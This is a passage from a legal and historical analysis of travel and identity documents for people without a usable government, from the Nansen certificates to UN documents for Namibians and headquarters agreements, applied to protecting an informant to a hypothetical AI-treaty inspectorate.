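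The arrangement probably succeeded because it was modest. Fifty-three countries eventually adopted it, including Germany, which was not then a League member and was sheltering several hundred thousand Russians. Nansen told the League's Assembly that the certificates helped governments count the refugees on their territory and made it easier for refugees to leave. The certificates also solved a diplomatic problem for governments that had recognized the Soviet Union, because those governments could now deal with its opponents through the League.

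The host states very much wanted refugees to leave. Poland and Romania had been insisting that large numbers of them go. In 1925 the International Labour Organization, which had taken over part of the refugee work, arranged for about 2,000 Russians to leave Bulgaria, mostly for France. Some governments gave certificates only to refugees who promised to leave.

Governments that adopted the model could still apply it restrictively. In the mid-1920s, émigré lawyers complained that some states refused certificates to anyone who had arrived after a fixed date. Other states demanded expensive notarized papers, or even a statement from the Soviet embassy that the applicant was not a Soviet citizen. The engineer would face the same difficulty if B's passport office asked for a letter from A's embassy.

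### Why the right of return decided the document's value

The right of return is a state's undertaking to readmit the holder of a travel document. With an ordinary passport, the holder's own country gives this undertaking. A stateless Russian had no such country, and under the 1922 arrangement even the state that issued the certificate could refuse to readmit its holder. Many governments therefore hesitated to put visas on the certificates.

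Refugees whom no country would readmit could end up in prison. White mentions a Russian in Marseille, Boris M., who went to prison nine times between 1932 and 1936 for vagrancy and for failing to obey an order to leave France, although no other country would take him.

The next agreements tried to correct this weakness. In 1924 Nansen proposed a similar certificate for the approximately 320,000 Armenian refugees, many of whom were in Greece and Syria. He recommended that governments allow holders to return unless there were special reasons not to, and the model form had a space for that permission. The plan also expressly required participating governments to recognize each other's certificates. Thirty-five governments accepted it, and it took effect without a conference.

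A 1926 arrangement, adopted by twenty-three governments, made it the general rule to put a return visa on the certificate of a Russian or Armenian refugee who was leaving the country, though governments kept the freedom to make exceptions. It also defined the two groups more precisely, which made it harder for states to exclude people through arrival dates or narrow readings of "Russian". The arrangement introduced a stamp costing five gold francs, and the proceeds financed a fund for refugees.

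A return clause is worth much less if the issuing state can cancel it while the holder is abroad. Governments argued over this in 1927, when they discussed papers for stateless people outside the recognized refugee groups. A committee of experts had proposed letting the issuing authority later delete the permission to return in grave cases, such as expulsion. The Dutch government objected that this made the clause's value very doubtful. The final recommendation allowed a state to strike out the clause only when it issued the document, though its authorities could still withdraw the whole document. Sixteen governments had adopted the 1927 recommendations by mid-1929, but Britain and Australia said that their papers would not mention return.

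Like those refugees, the engineer has an interest in a promise that holds under political pressure. Suppose B issues a travel document and the engineer flies to C for a medical appointment. If B can cancel the return clause that afternoon at A's request, C risks having to keep the engineer, so its consul would have good reason to refuse the visa.

Canada's conduct suggests that a right of return was not always enough to win acceptance. Its government refused to recognize the certificate, saying it could not send back immigrants who turned out to be undesirable. Czechoslovakia, Romania, Poland and Greece eventually agreed to readmit holders for five years, which should have met the objection, but Canada still refused. White cites the historian Churchill-Kaprelian, who argues that the objection was a cover for not wanting Russian and Armenian refugees. Other Canadian rules support this reading,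 since they required most refugees to have $250 and to travel directly from their country of birth or citizenship.

### The United States and the League's certificate

The United States never joined the League, but it had its own way of handling travellers without usable passports. In September 1922 Ughet, the financial attaché of Russia's former government, asked the State Department how the new certificates would affect Russian refugees. Poole, chief of its Division of Eastern European Affairs, replied in October that he saw no cause for concern. American consuls already used Form 228 for people who had no passport, or had one from a government that Washington did not recognize. Applicants declared their identity and nationality on the form, and a consul who granted a visa put it on the same form.

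Poole thought a certificate like the one the League proposed would presumably help applicants by giving the consul more evidence, though not necessarily conclusive evidence. The United States could use the certificate as evidence without joining the League or promising it anything. C's consuls could likewise treat a letter from the inspectorate about the engineer as evidence, even if C had not joined the AI treaty.

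The League's Secretary-General wrote to the American Secretary of State in June 1924, and Washington sent further messages through its minister in Switzerland that August and October. According to the Department of State, the United States accepted the certificates "in lieu of passports", but White writes that it refused to recognize the Nansen passport. The State Department's account deserves more weight on whether consuls could accept the certificates, because it describes its own government's practice.

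But a state could accept someone's papers without admitting them as an immigrant. When the Nansen Office later asked governments about settling refugees, the United States replied that its immigration laws prevented it from absorbing them, as JTA's *U.S. Cannot Absorb Refugees, League Told* reported.

### Consular services from the League

Even a refugee who never travelled needed papers that a home government would normally supply. A Russian refugee in Lyon might have to prove a marriage in Odessa or the authenticity of a school certificate. Foreigners usually asked their consul for such help, but the refugee had no consul.

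On 30 June 1928 governments adopted an arrangement on the legal status of Russian and Armenian refugees. It recommended letting the League's representatives certify refugees' identity, civil status and signatures, and confirm that old documents had been valid under the law of the country of origin. It also recommended letting them vouch for a refugee's character and recommend refugees to government offices and schools. These services are called quasi-consular because they resemble a consul's, although the League had no nationals to represent.

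The same arrangement recommended replacing the statement that the certificate was not valid for the return journey with one saying that it was valid for return until it expired. Ten states and the Saar, a territory then under League administration, adopted the arrangement. White gives thirteen, which is the Intergovernmental Committee on Refugees' figure for a separate arrangement of the same date that extended the certificate to Assyrian, Turkish and other refugees.

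France and Belgium went further and made an agreement between them on the functions of the League's representatives. In France, civil documents certified by the representative counted as evidence in court. Bulgaria adopted the system informally, while Poland, Romania and Switzerland rejected this role for the League.

The representative in France could do this work only with the government's permission. Emerson (1945), in *International Assistance to Refugees*, explains that France had given the representative an exequatur, the authorization a host state gives a foreign consul. During the Second World War the Vichy government closed the office under German pressure, and in December 1941 it denounced the agreement with Belgium. A French bureau for stateless people took over some of the work. After the liberation France declared the denunciation void, restored the agreement from November 1944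 and let the League's new representative use the bureau's premises rent-free.

An AI inspectorate could use this model for a reporter who cannot safely approach a home consulate. If B agreed, the inspectorate could certify the engineer's marriage or qualifications, and B could instruct its courts and offices to accept the certificates. The agreement should require B to give long notice before ending it, because otherwise a change of government might make the papers useless within weeks.

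### The 1933 Convention

The arrangements of the 1920s were largely recommendations, and a French court held that the 1928 arrangement on legal status did not bind the states that had signed it. The émigré lawyers therefore pressed for a treaty, and in October 1933 a conference in Geneva adopted the Convention relating to the International Status of Refugees. It covered Russians, Armenians and the groups that governments had added in 1928.

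Each state that joined agreed to issue Nansen certificates, valid for at least a year, to refugees residing regularly in its territory. The certificate had to authorize both departure and return, and a holder could come back before it expired without asking a consul. But the Intergovernmental Committee on Refugees thought states could still make exceptions, because a 1935 model form allowed them.

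Under the Convention, states also agreed not to expel refugees whom they had authorized to live on their territory, or turn them back at the border, except for reasons of national security or public order. This was an early treaty form of non-refoulement, but it did not give newcomers a right to enter. Refugees also gained access to the courts and better treatment in welfare and taxation. Restrictions on foreign workers were not to apply to some refugees, including those who had lived in the country for at least three years or had married one of its nationals.

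Only eight states ratified the treaty, some with reservations. Czechoslovakia, for example, rejected the provisions on work. Nine others, including the United States, declared that they applied its provisions in practice without joining, which left them free to stop.

The binding obligations of the 1933 Convention helped Nansen refugees in wartime France. The Vichy government intended to denounce the Convention as well, but had not done so before the liberation. Emerson reports that the refugees still received its benefits even while the League's office was closed.

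### How many governments, and how many certificates?

The numbers below are the Intergovernmental Committee on Refugees' counts for the main agreements on Russian and Armenian refugees.

| Agreement | Could the holder return to the issuing state? | Governments that accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1922, Russians | Only with special permission | 53 |
| 1924, Armenians | Permission recommended unless there were special reasons against it | 35 |
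| 1926, both groups | Yes as a general rule, with exceptions | 23 |
| 1928, legal status | Yes, under a recommended statement on the certificate | 10 and the Saar |
| 1933 Convention | Yes, under a binding treaty | 8 |

Fewer states accepted the later agreements, which required them to promise more. The added demands were probably not the only reason, since many of the 53 countries had few refugees and little cause to negotiate further details. The 1933 treaty also needed ratification, and unemployment had by then made governments more protective of their own workers. Even so, the table gives reason to doubt that the 53 acceptances show states will readily grant strong rights to people without a government.

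Popular histories usually say that 52 governments recognized the Nansen passport and that refugees received about 450,000 of them. The first figure is close to the committee's 53 for the 1922 arrangement, but far fewer governments accepted the later improvements. Some of the 31 governments on Nansen's 1923 list had also adopted the system only in principle.

The figure of 450,000 is harder to support. Each government issued its own certificates, often for a year at a time, so a count of certificates could include the same person repeatedly. A minister told Parliament that Britain did not record how many residents had received Nansen passports elsewhere (Hansard, 1941). League officials estimated in 1930 that Europe had 400,000 to 500,000 Russian refugees, so the 450,000 figure may be an estimate of how many people were eligible for certificates. It is safer to use it as a rough guide to the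 scale of the system than as a count of documents.

### A proposal to issue papers in an organization's name

In 1945 the staff of the Intergovernmental Committee on Refugees considered giving an international body a larger role and drafted two versions of a new agreement. One followed the Nansen model. Under the other, governments would still issue the document, but "on behalf of the Intergovernmental Committee", whose authority would give it its international value.

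The staff saw two advantages in the second version. A single issuing authority would make the document uniform, so border police would soon learn to recognize it, and issuing it would suit a body whose job was to protect refugees. But national officials would still grant permission to return in their own government's name. The staff regarded that permission as a matter of state sovereignty, because the refugee would be returning to a state's territory.

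Experts from seven countries met in London that August and chose the Nansen model, but their report did not explain why. Their draft, which led to an agreement in London in October 1946, had the participating states issue the document themselves. The document's cover would say only that governments had made the agreement under the committee's auspices.

The staff also expected that some states in the Americas might not want to issue special documents, and suggested that these states could join and promise only to recognize other states' papers. An AI treaty could offer the same choice. State C might be willing to put a visa in a document that State B had issued to the engineer, even if C did not want to set up a passport scheme for reporters.

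### Articles 25 and 28 of the 1951 Refugee Convention

The 1951 Refugee Convention kept the same division of labour. States issue the Article 28 travel document and must readmit its holder. Under the Convention's schedule, the issuing state may shorten the period for return in exceptional cases, or if it has allowed the refugee to stay only for a fixed time. The period must still be at least three months, the same minimum as in the 1945 draft.

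If the engineer qualifies as a refugee and B issues an Article 28 document, C's consul can rely on B's duty to take the engineer back. With a booklet from the inspectorate, the consul would have that assurance only if a state had agreed to take the engineer back. For the same reason, the UN later sought return agreements for the documents it gave Namibians.

Article 25 gives international bodies a possible role in other paperwork. When a refugee needs help from a foreign country's authorities to exercise a right but cannot turn to them, the state where the refugee lives must arrange for its own authorities or an "international authority" to help. That authority must provide, or supervise the provision of, the documents and certifications that foreigners would normally get from or through their own governments. These papers replace the official originals and must be accepted as true unless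 there is proof to the contrary.

Article 25 covers much of the work that the League's representatives did in France, such as certifying a marriage or a refugee's civil status. It does not name the international authority, so its wording allows a body other than UNHCR. But the state of residence decides whether to use such a body. An inspectorate would need B's agreement to open an office there and certify documents under the article, and it could do so only for reporters who are refugees.

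Article 25 also leaves Articles 27 and 28 unaffected, so states still have the duty to issue identity papers and travel documents. It therefore does not authorize an organization to issue passports, and it is a weak legal basis for identity cards such as those UNHCR issues. With B's agreement, the inspectorate could certify the engineer's marriage or degree under Article 25, but the engineer would still need a travel document from B and a visa from C.

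## When have international bodies issued documents to people who are not their staff?

From December 1970 the United Nations issued travel documents in its own name to Namibians living abroad, who did not have to be UN staff. More than 90 states agreed to accept these documents, which makes Namibia the strongest precedent for an AI inspectorate that wants to give the engineer a travel document. But the UN issued them as Namibia's lawful administrator, and the inspectorate would not administer any country.

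### How the UN became Namibia's administrator

Namibia, then called South West Africa, was a former German colony that South Africa had governed since the First World War under a mandate from the League of Nations. In October 1966 the UN General Assembly terminated the mandate. In May 1967 it created a council of eleven states to administer the territory until independence, and a year later it renamed this body the UN Council for Namibia.

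The Assembly intended the Council to sit in the territory, but South Africa refused to leave, so the Council governed from abroad as far as it could. According to *Article 81*, a chapter in the United Nations' record of its own practice, the Council joined the Food and Agriculture Organization and the International Labour Organization as a full member on Namibia's behalf. In 1974 it decreed that any mining rights South Africa had granted without the Council's consent were void. It also considered levying taxes.

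In June 1971 the International Court of Justice advised that South Africa's presence in Namibia was illegal and that UN members had to recognize the illegality. The UN Council for Namibia believed this considerably strengthened its position. It had already issued its first travel documents six months earlier, on the authority of General Assembly resolutions. In those resolutions, the Assembly told the Council to work on the documents but only appealed to other states to recognize them.

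### From a "United Nations passport" to the first two documents

The idea came from Namibians. By November 1967 the United Nations Council for Namibia had received applications for a "United Nations passport" from people abroad who said they were citizens of South West Africa. *The United Nations Travel and Identity Document for Namibians* (1971) notes that most Namibians who already had travel documents held those issued to refugees under the Refugee Convention. Host governments had given others special passports or papers, and one woman had acquired a foreign passport by marriage.

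The Council decided to issue its own documents, probably in part for political reasons, when it could have relied on these arrangements and asked more host states to issue refugee documents. The Council's documents identified their holders as Namibians under Namibia's lawful administration, while refugee documents would have identified them as people who had fled.

The Council expected more states to accept its travel document if it included a right of return. But South Africa controlled Namibia's borders, so the Council could not promise to readmit anyone. Another state had to promise readmission, and Tanzania and Zambia were the obvious candidates because most Namibians abroad lived there.

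Zambia and Tanzania agreed to the scheme in principle in 1968, but the details took much longer to settle. Two members of the Council and its acting commissioner visited Lusaka and Dar es Salaam in February 1969, but some points remained unresolved. The Council accepted that two countries could not take responsibility for every Namibian's return, and promised to look for other states that would give residence to Namibians who had left Tanzania or Zambia without a right to go back.

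The same mission raised the question of residence for Namibians with African ministers meeting in Addis Ababa. Most responded favourably, but many stressed that they would accept only Namibians who were qualified for vacant jobs or had some other means of support. Even these governments, which were among the Namibians' closest allies, treated permission to live in a country as separate from a travel document. State C could well make the same distinction in the engineer's case.

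In December 1968 the Secretary-General wrote to every UN member state asking it to recognize the documents as valid, subject to its usual visa requirements. By October 1969 forty governments had replied, most of them favourably.

In July 1970 the Council signed agreements with Zambia and Uganda that secured the right of return to those countries. The commissioner's office in Lusaka issued the first two documents on 30 December 1970 to Namibians living in Zambia who had won scholarships in Europe. Sen (1971) informed the Security Council in *Letter dated 8 February 1971 from the President* that Zambia had written a right of return into both documents, valid for two years.

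A European consul who looked at one of these documents could see that the UN vouched for the student as a Namibian and that Zambia had promised to take the student back afterwards. But a degree can easily take more than two years, and a student whose right of return ran out halfway through would have needed Zambia to extend it.

### Ninety acceptances and seven promises of return

By the end of 1978 the UN had issued 789 documents, almost all of them in Lusaka. More than 90 countries had agreed to accept them as valid, but only seven had signed right-of-return agreements: Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria, Tanzania, Uganda, Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) and Zambia.

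Many governments accepted the Nansen certificate, but few would commit to readmitting its holders. A similar gap did less harm to the Namibians, because a traveller needs only one state to return to. Once Zambia had promised to readmit a student, Sweden or India could grant a visa at little risk. An inspectorate could therefore begin with a firm promise of readmission from state B, then ask many other states to promise only to accept the document.

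Relying on a few states is also risky. If Zambia had changed its mind in 1975, most holders would have lost the assurance that made their documents useful, and the Council had no territory of its own to offer instead. The agreements did have legal force. The UN's Legal Counsel described them as valid international agreements, although an independent Namibia would be free to decide whether to keep them. An inspectorate should try to sign up several return states before it issues its first booklet.

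Acceptance of the documents also helped the Council politically, because in a number of cases it understood a government's recognition of the document to imply recognition of the Council itself. Some governments that had doubted whether the documents were necessary or desirable later became more positive. An inspectorate should want acceptance of its documents to carry no political meaning. If C's acceptance of the engineer's booklet implied that A had broken the AI treaty, C might refuse it to avoid a quarrel with A. The treaty could state that a government which accepts the document takes no position on the holder's allegations.

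### The visa that did not get its holder onto the aircraft

In 1972 the Council also tried to decide who could enter Namibia, as a government would. The executive director of an American campaign group on Africa asked it for a visa, and the Council issued one to test whether South Africa would comply with the UN's decisions and the court's 1971 opinion.

South Africa did not comply. The visa holder reported that the airline's service manager had stopped him from boarding on the South African government's instructions. The Council had a much better legal claim to decide who could enter Namibia, but South African officials would be waiting at the airport there, and the airline obeyed them.

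The UN's travel documents worked because the governments that controlled the relevant borders had all agreed. Zambia let its residents leave and come back, and European states let them in. In the engineer's case, the airline would also have to know that C had agreed to accept the booklet. Airlines now check passengers' papers against databases of entry rules, and they could refuse to let the engineer board with a booklet they didn't recognize. The inspectorate would have to make sure that C's acceptance appeared in those databases before anyone travelled.

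The director of another organization asked the Council for a visa the following year. The Council replied that the request had come too late to act on, but reported it to the Assembly as evidence that acceptance of its authority was growing. This overstated the request's significance, because it showed support from a private organization, not from the government that controlled the airport.

### What happened after 1978

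The scheme grew considerably. The Council kept negotiating with governments, and Botswana signed an agreement on the documents in August 1981 (United Nations, *Text of the agreement between the Republic of Botswana*, 1983). Later editions of the UN's record of practice report that the Council continued to issue, renew and cancel documents, but give no new total. The Council's annual reports give figures for individual offices.

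| Period | Office | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| December 1970 to 1978 | All | 789 issued |
| Reporting period to 1985 | Lusaka | Issued to more than 2,500 people |
| Reporting period to 1985 | Gaborone | 17 processed |
| June 1988 to 1989 | Lusaka | 2,034 issued, 2,149 renewed, 405 cancelled |
| 1989, during the return home | Luanda | 500 issued |

In one reporting period in the mid-1980s, the United Nations office in Lusaka issued documents to more than three times as many people as the whole scheme had served in its first eight years. The figures show that a small international office can run a passport service for thousands of people, though they can't be added together to give the number of holders, because one person could receive several documents over the years. An inspectorate would probably need far fewer documents, perhaps only dozens.

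After issuing documents, the Lusaka office also dealt with embassies over visas. In 1989, nearly two decades after the first document, it was still answering questions from foreign governments and UN agencies about whether the documents were valid. The United Nations office in Gaborone had to obtain transit visas and letters guaranteeing safe passage for Namibian refugees who wanted to reach asylum in Zambia or Zimbabwe. Zambia had been among the first states to promise Namibians a right of return, yet refugees still needed special permission to cross it. An inspectorate that issued documents would need staff who could take a call from a border post at night and confirm that a document was genuine.

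The scheme lost its purpose when South Africa agreed to withdraw. In 1989 the Luanda office helped UNHCR register and repatriate 35,000 exiles, and demand for the Council's documents rose as people prepared to go home. Namibia became independent in March 1990 and could then issue its own passports.

### Kosovo, where the UN controlled the territory

The UN governed Kosovo in fact as well as in law. Security Council resolution 1244 of June 1999, adopted after NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, authorized an interim UN administration but left Kosovo formally within Yugoslavia. The UN mission, UNMIK, took over legislative and executive power. Serbian forces had taken or destroyed the papers of many Kosovo Albanians during the expulsions that spring, and few of these people wanted to ask Belgrade for new ones.

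In March 2000 UNMIK, the UN mission in Kosovo, used its legislative power to set up a civil registry by regulation. A second regulation that month, number 2000/18, allowed the registry to issue travel documents to Kosovo's habitual residents, including people born in Kosovo, people with a parent born there, and people who had lived there for at least five years. The document did not give its holder a nationality, since UNMIK had no power to grant one.

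UNMIK had two advantages over the Council for Namibia. Its staff could check an applicant's story against local records and witnesses, whereas the Council's officials in Lusaka could not visit a village in Namibia to confirm a date of birth. UNMIK also controlled Kosovo's entry points, so it could readmit the holders of its documents, and a foreign consul did not need a third country's promise to take them back.

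Even so, each foreign government decided for itself whether to accept the document. Security Council resolution 1244, which created the administration, was binding, but it did not mention travel documents and so did not require states to honour them. The United States and many European governments accepted UNMIK's document for visas, but holders could not count on acceptance everywhere. The document's neutral status was useful because a government that opposed independence for Kosovo could put a visa on a UN document without implying that Kosovo was a state.

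Kosovo's declaration of independence in February 2008 ended the scheme. The new government began issuing passports that summer, and UNMIK stopped issuing its documents. Some states that did not recognize Kosovo refused the new passports, which made it hard for residents to visit them. UNMIK has continued to certify civil documents from Kosovo for governments that will not deal directly with Kosovo's authorities. This is similar to what the League's representatives did for Russian refugees, and it requires much less power than issuing a passport.

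### Does the precedent depend on administering a territory?

The UN's own lawyers thought that the Namibian precedent might have limited application elsewhere. The next edition of the United Nations' *Article 81*, which covers the years to 1984, says that the use of the General Assembly's practices on Namibia as precedents "may be restricted" because their legitimacy came from the Assembly's position as the territory's administrator. The Assembly called Namibia a unique instance of direct UN responsibility for bringing a people to independence.

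An inspectorate that cites Namibia or Kosovo as proof of its own powers faces a serious objection, because the UN had authority to govern those territories. Issuing travel documents is an ordinary part of governing, so an organization with that authority hardly needs a separate clause about passports. An inspectorate needs one because it has authority only to verify a treaty.

Governing a territory also determines who can apply. The Council issued documents to Namibians, and UNMIK to Kosovo's habitual residents. Both groups existed before the UN issued any documents, and other states could understand who belonged to them. An inspectorate would have to define its own group, such as people its director certifies as at risk because they gave it information. States might worry that the director would certify too many people, or someone wanted by a court for an ordinary crime. A limit on numbers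 and a review by someone outside the inspectorate would make the definition easier to accept.

The Namibian case shows, however, that an organization can issue working travel documents without controlling any territory. The UN Council for Namibia never controlled any part of Namibia's border, but students travelled to Europe and back on its documents. Zambia and six other states gave the holders a right of return. They could have done the same for people the UN was protecting for some other reason, because the mechanism did not depend on the holders being Namibian.

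An inspectorate can copy the design of the Namibian scheme more easily than the political support behind it. By the 1970s most governments wanted to be seen opposing South African rule in Namibia, and accepting the UN's document was an easy way to do so. The engineer's state A could be a rich country with many trading partners and a veto in the Security Council. Governments that had little to lose by accepting the Council for Namibia's documents might hesitate for years over one that embarrassed A. The inspectorate should therefore not expect ninety acceptances. It would do better to have states agree to accept its documents in the treaty itself, before anyone knows which state the first reporter will come from.

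A travel document from the inspectorate would also reduce the engineer's privacy, because any hotel clerk or border guard who saw it could infer that the engineer had probably informed on a government. Namibians who carried UN documents revealed their opposition to South Africa, but many exiles were already declaring that in public. An ordinary travel document from B would reveal much less, which may be the best reason for the inspectorate to let a state issue the document.

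### The Red Cross document for a single journey

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) governs no one, but it has issued more than half a million emergency travel documents since 1945. It is a private Swiss association, not an intergovernmental organization, although states have given it tasks in the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on protecting people in war. The documents are for people who have no valid papers and no way of getting any. These people may be returning home after a war, joining relatives abroad or moving to a country that has agreed to take them.

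The ICRC's travel document is free and valid for one journey. The ICRC issues it only after the destination state has promised a visa and the state where the applicant is has given permission to leave. The Namibian students needed a right of return because they were going abroad for a few years. People with an ICRC document normally intend to stay at their destination, so the visa matters most, and the document does not guarantee that any state will take them back.

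This could be enough for the engineer once C has granted a visa and residence. The ICRC could issue a document in B, and the engineer could fly to C and apply there for longer-lasting papers. If the engineer were still inside A, the ICRC would need A's permission for the engineer to leave, and A is the government least likely to give it. People can use this kind of document to travel once governments have agreed on where they should go, but it does not override a country's refusal to let them leave.

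War criminals exploited the ICRC's travel document in its first years. Europe was full of people without papers, and the ICRC's delegations in Italy could not investigate each applicant's past. They often had to accept the name and birthplace an applicant gave, backed by a letter from a charity or a priest. The historian Gerald Steinacher estimates in *Nazis on the Run* (2011) that the ICRC had issued about 120,000 travel documents by 1951, and describes how references from a Vatican relief mission helped some fugitives obtain them.

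Adolf Eichmann, who had organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps, received an ICRC travel document in Genoa in 1950 under the name Riccardo Klement. He used it to sail to Argentina, where he lived until Israeli agents seized him ten years later. Josef Mengele, the Auschwitz doctor, had left for Argentina in 1949 as Helmut Gregor, also with an ICRC document. The vast majority of applicants were probably ordinary displaced people. But fugitives whose false names had been supported by a priest's letter now had those names on a document from a respected humanitarian body, and consuls put visas on it.

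This problem would be worse for an inspectorate, because a protected person may have a good reason to travel under a new name. If the inspectorate put a false name on its own document, it would be asking border officials to trust something it knew was untrue. States would be right to object unless they had agreed to the practice and could confidentially check the person's real identity. A government with its own witness protection programme could handle a change of name much better. For a reporter travelling under a real name, the inspectorate should at least take fingerprints, record how it checked the person's identity, and refuse to issue a document based on a reference alone.

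### What a UNHCR card is worth

UNHCR issues identity cards and certificates to refugees and asylum seekers, mostly in countries where the government does not register them itself. A typical card has a photograph and a registration number, and identifies its holder to the authorities as being under UNHCR's protection. The card is not a travel document, and its value varies greatly from one country to another. It is probably the closest existing model for a card that an inspectorate could give the engineer on arrival in B.

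In Egypt, which has joined the Refugee Convention, UNHCR registered refugees for decades under an agreement with the government. Refugees could use their UNHCR card to apply to the immigration authorities for a residence permit, which the state granted. In December 2024, Egypt adopted a law that transfers decisions on refugee status to a government committee.

Malaysia has not joined the Convention, and its law does not recognize refugees. UNHCR's card has no formal legal force there. Police often release people who show one, particularly after UNHCR has confirmed that it is genuine, but this depends on the individual officer. Cardholders have no general right to work and can still be held in immigration detention.

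India has not joined the Convention either, and events there in 2025 showed that a refugee card gives little protection when the government ignores it. In May, the authorities in Delhi detained dozens of Rohingya, a persecuted minority from Myanmar. Tom Andrews, the UN's special rapporteur on Myanmar, said that many of them, perhaps all, held refugee identity documents. According to the reports he was investigating, officials flew about 40 of them to the Andaman Islands, put them on a naval vessel, and forced them into the sea near Myanmar in life jackets.

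Lawyers for the Rohingya went to India's Supreme Court. The government replied that India was not a party to the Refugee Convention and did not accept UNHCR's recognition of the Rohingya as refugees. The judges doubted the account of what had happened at sea and declined to order an immediate halt to deportations. Human Rights Watch reported in August that India had also expelled at least 192 Rohingya to Bangladesh since May, although UNHCR had registered them.

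In October 2025, a Sudanese man who had lived in India since 2013 asked the court for protection, and his lawyer pointed out that UNHCR had given him a refugee card. Justice Surya Kant was also dismissive, replying that the agency had opened a "showroom" in India and was issuing certificates. The remark was not a ruling on the cards' legal effect, but it would not encourage police to respect them.

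India may well have violated the rule of non-refoulement, whether or not the people it expelled had cards. A card is supposed to help in the hours before a lawyer can make that argument, when an officer is deciding whether to let someone go. For that, the state has to tell its officers how to treat the card. Before the inspectorate gives the engineer a card in B, B's interior ministry should tell the police in writing to accept it as proof of identity, to call the inspectorate before detaining the holder, and not to contact A's embassy.

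## Can a headquarters agreement give a protected person the right to enter and stay?

A state that hosts an international organization agrees, in a headquarters agreement, to let in the people the organization works with. The agreement could also contain the instructions to police that the inspectorate would want from state B. An agreement on the usual model would probably allow the engineer to enter B for interviews and prevent B from removing the engineer until the interviews ended. It would not normally give the engineer a right to stay afterwards.

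### Who must the host state admit?

The agreement on the UN's seat in New York, which the Secretary-General presented to the General Assembly in United Nations (1947), bars American authorities from obstructing certain people's travel to or from the headquarters district. Section 11 covers diplomats, UN officials, experts on mission, accredited journalists, representatives of recognized non-governmental organizations, and anyone else the UN invites to the district on official business. The duty applies even if the United States is on bad terms with the traveller's government.

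Austria made a similar promise about the IAEA's seat in Vienna. The list of people covered by Section 27 of the 1957 agreement, reprinted in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959), also ends with people invited on official business. Austria must facilitate their entry and stay, protect them on the way to and from the seat, and let them leave. The IAEA's head has to give the government their names before they arrive.

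The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has its seat in The Hague. Its agreement with the Netherlands, which its member states approved in OPCW (1997), has no clause on invited persons, but it does cover experts. An expert is anyone who consults with the OPCW "in any way, at its request", unless they are on its staff or attached to a state's permanent representative. Inspectors who wanted to talk to an engineer could therefore ask for technical advice, and the engineer would probably qualify as an expert.

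The International Criminal Court (ICC), also in The Hague, needs witnesses, so its *Headquarters Agreement between the International Criminal Court and the host State* gives them a right of unimpeded entry once the court's chief administrator, the Registrar, has notified the Dutch authorities. The same right applies to "other persons required to be present at the seat of the Court", a category that would suit an informant who talks to investigators but never appears at a trial. Both groups are immune from arrest, including for things they did before they arrived in the Netherlands. The engineer would value this, because A might want B to arrest the engineer for copying files.

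The agreements differ on families. The OPCW agreement covers an expert's spouse and dependent children, and the ICC agreement gives people who accompany a witness the same help with visas as the witness. The IAEA agreement's clause on invited persons does not mention relatives. An engineer who had to come alone might reasonably refuse, since A could punish the family left behind.

### Who issues the visa and the identity card?

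Under all four agreements, the host state issues the visa, free of charge and as promptly as possible. The organization can only vouch for the traveller. US immigration law has a special visa class, C-2, for journalists, representatives of non-governmental organizations and invited persons travelling to the UN. The government can confine holders to the area around the headquarters, and they generally cannot switch to another temporary status, such as student status.

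Even senior staff depend on documents from the host country. The Dutch government issues the OPCW's Director-General with an identity card that bears a photograph and identifies the holder to all Dutch authorities. Austria does the same for IAEA officials. When an official leaves the ICC, the court must promptly return the card to the Dutch foreign ministry. The ministry's *Protocol Guide for International organisations* contains its own interpretation of the rules. UN officials from abroad usually live in New York on an American G-4 visa and must normally leave when the job ends. American law lets some apply to stay permanently after they retire, but only after many years of residence.

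Experts at the IAEA and the OPCW also receive cards issued by the host state. An ICC witness has no right to one and has only the court's certificate. If the engineer had to deal with a police officer or a landlord in B, a card from B's foreign ministry would be far more useful than such a certificate.

The Dutch rules for ICC interns show how closely a host state can control a longer stay. The Netherlands registers interns for up to a year and can extend this once, by another year, in exceptional circumstances. Interns must show that they have enough money and health insurance, and promise to leave within fifteen days of finishing the internship. A government that sets these conditions for interns will probably also have questions about an informant who has no country to return to.

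### When can the host remove someone?

Under the New York agreement, the United States may not make a person leave because of what they did in their official capacity. If they abuse the privilege of residence through activities outside that capacity, the United States can use its ordinary immigration law against them, but the Secretary of State must approve the proceedings after consulting the UN. The Austrian agreement similarly requires the foreign minister to consult the IAEA's head, who can appear in the proceedings on the person's behalf. The OPCW's head has the same right when the Netherlands wants to expel an expert.

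| Seat | Status the engineer could use | Length of stay | Papers | Grounds for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN, New York | Person invited on official business | No fixed limit, but tied to the business | American visa | Abuse of residence outside official activities |
| IAEA, Vienna | Invited person or expert | No fixed limit, but tied to the business | Austrian visa, and an Austrian card for experts | Abuse of the right of residence |
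| OPCW, The Hague | Expert | No fixed limit, but tied to the consultation | Dutch visa and card | Abuse of the right of residence |
| ICC, The Hague | Witness or other person whose presence the court requires | As long as the court needs the person, plus fifteen days | Dutch visa and court certificate | Ordinary Dutch law after protection ends |

These safeguards would help the engineer if A pressed B for a quick deportation. B's foreign minister would have to approve the proceedings personally, and the inspectorate would hear about them in time to object.

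A host state might be able to use security concerns to avoid the safeguards. Section 47 of the IAEA agreement lets Austria ask for precautions that affect any part of the agreement, but Austria and the IAEA must agree on them. The ICC agreement lets the Netherlands attach conditions to a witness's visa to protect public order or the witness's safety, after asking for the court's views. Neither clause expressly lets the host refuse a witness or guest on security grounds alone.

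Someone who settles in the host state can lose part of this protection. OPCW experts who are Dutch citizens or permanent residents have no immunity from arrest under the agreement. Austria reserves the right to limit the privileges of its own citizens and of stateless people who live there. So if A stripped the engineer of nationality after the engineer moved to Vienna, the engineer could have fewer privileges than on arrival.

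### What happens after the engineer has given evidence?

An engineer invited to Vienna under the IAEA's agreement with Austria probably has no right under it to stay indefinitely. Section 27 allows Austria to remove people on the agreement's list only for abusing the right of residence, and the engineer could argue that overstaying because home is dangerous isn't abuse. Austria would answer that the list covers people invited on official business, so a guest whose business is over is no longer on it. The agreement's stated purpose, which is to let the IAEA do its work, supports Austria's reading. The IAEA could extend the business with follow-up interviews, but after about a year these would start to look like a pretext.

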